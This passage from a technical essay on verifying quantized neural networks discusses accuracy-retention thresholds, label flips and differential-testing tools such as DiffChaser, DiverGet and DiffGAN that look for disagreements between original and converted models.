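A rule that a converted model must keep 99% of its original accuracy allows ResNet-50 to lose 0.76 points. Under this rule, Krishnamoorthi's MobileNet v1 with asymmetric per-channel scales would pass (70.9% before conversion, 70.3% after), and MobileNet v2 would fail (71.9% before, 69.7% after).

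More recent targets use the 16-bit model as the baseline. NVIDIA lists 99% of the FP16 score for DeepSeek-R1, a language model, and 99% of the BF16 score for Wan2.2, a video generator. These targets cannot reveal damage already present in the 16-bit version. For the image generator SDXL, MLCommons sets lower and upper limits on two quality scores, so a model that scores unexpectedly well also fails.

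Miro Hodak, a co-chair of MLPerf's inference group, said that systems using much lower-precision formats still met the benchmark's accuracy targets (AIwire, 2025). The companies that submit these systems choose and tune their own conversions, though, so this shows that good 4-bit versions of the benchmark's models exist. A developer who uses a converter's default settings may do worse.

The rule that a network must keep 99% of the original's accuracy catches collapse on ImageNet, where a constant answer scores 0.1%. It misses the collapse on the machine parts, where the collapsed network's 95.0% is 99.5% of the original's 95.5%. If the most common label covers 95% of the inputs, a collapsed network passes whenever the original scores 95.9% or less.

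The rule also doesn't limit flips. By a formula from Rababah and colleagues, two models that score 76.46% and 75.70% must both be right on at least 52.16% of the inputs, the amount by which their scores together exceed 100%. In principle, a ResNet-50 that just passes could switch almost 48% of its answers between right and wrong. Real conversions that keep their accuracy switch far fewer.

A limit on flips has to allow for changes that the conversion did not cause. Blagojevich and Sunderland saw up to 22 of 2,400 answers change after a restart with identical settings, so a limit of 0.5% could reject a model because of a restart alone. A limit of 1% would reject all four of Rane's image recipes that kept their accuracy.

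The right limit on changed answers depends on how much harm a changed answer does. For an app that sorts holiday photographs, replacing one doubtful dog breed with another matters little. Shin works on cars, in which two computers may check each other's answers. Two different INT8 kernels disagreed on about 4% of photographs. At ten images a second, and if video frames behaved like separate photographs, that would mean a disagreement every 2.5 seconds on average. Such a system needs identical kernels or a rule that tolerates brief disagreements. An inspection line might limit newly missed defects and ignore other changes.

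### Programs that search for disagreements

Researchers have also written programs that create inputs on which the original and converted networks disagree. An early one is DiffChaser (Xie et al., 2019). It starts from an input that both networks label the same way, makes altered copies and combines pairs of them. It then selects copies for the next round, favoring those for which one network gives similar probabilities to its top label and a lower-ranked one, because such inputs are close to changing label.

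*Finding Deviated Behaviors of the Compressed DNN Models for Image Classifications* (2021) points out two weaknesses in DiffChaser. Its score measures how uncertain one network's prediction is but not how far the two networks differ, so the search can stall at inputs where both predictions are uncertain in the same way. It also has to run the two networks thousands of times to find one disagreement, which is too slow for a phone or sensor.

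Later programs use different kinds of test input. *DiverGet* (2022) tests networks that classify images with many wavelength bands, such as those from satellites. It uses distortions that could occur naturally, where DiffChaser adds random noise, and it found more disagreements than DiffChaser in the paper's own comparison. *DiffGAN* (2024) generates new images with a network trained to produce realistic ones, so its tests are not limited to altered copies of existing photographs. It also notes that no single measure of how thoroughly a test exercises a network's internal units was consistently best at finding disagreements in quantized networks.

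An input generated to make the two networks disagree proves that they differ, but not that users will notice. Almost any rounding moves the boundary between two labels slightly, so a thorough search will usually find an input that falls between the old boundary and the new one. A random sample of real inputs gives a better estimate of how often answers change in use. For a quick check, existing photographs with small margins take less work, since selecting them requires only the original network.

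Searches are more useful when a rare disagreement would be dangerous and the developer wants examples to study. They are less likely to find a failure that someone has planted to appear only when the input contains a particular pattern, because the networks' uncertainty does not guide the search toward that pattern.
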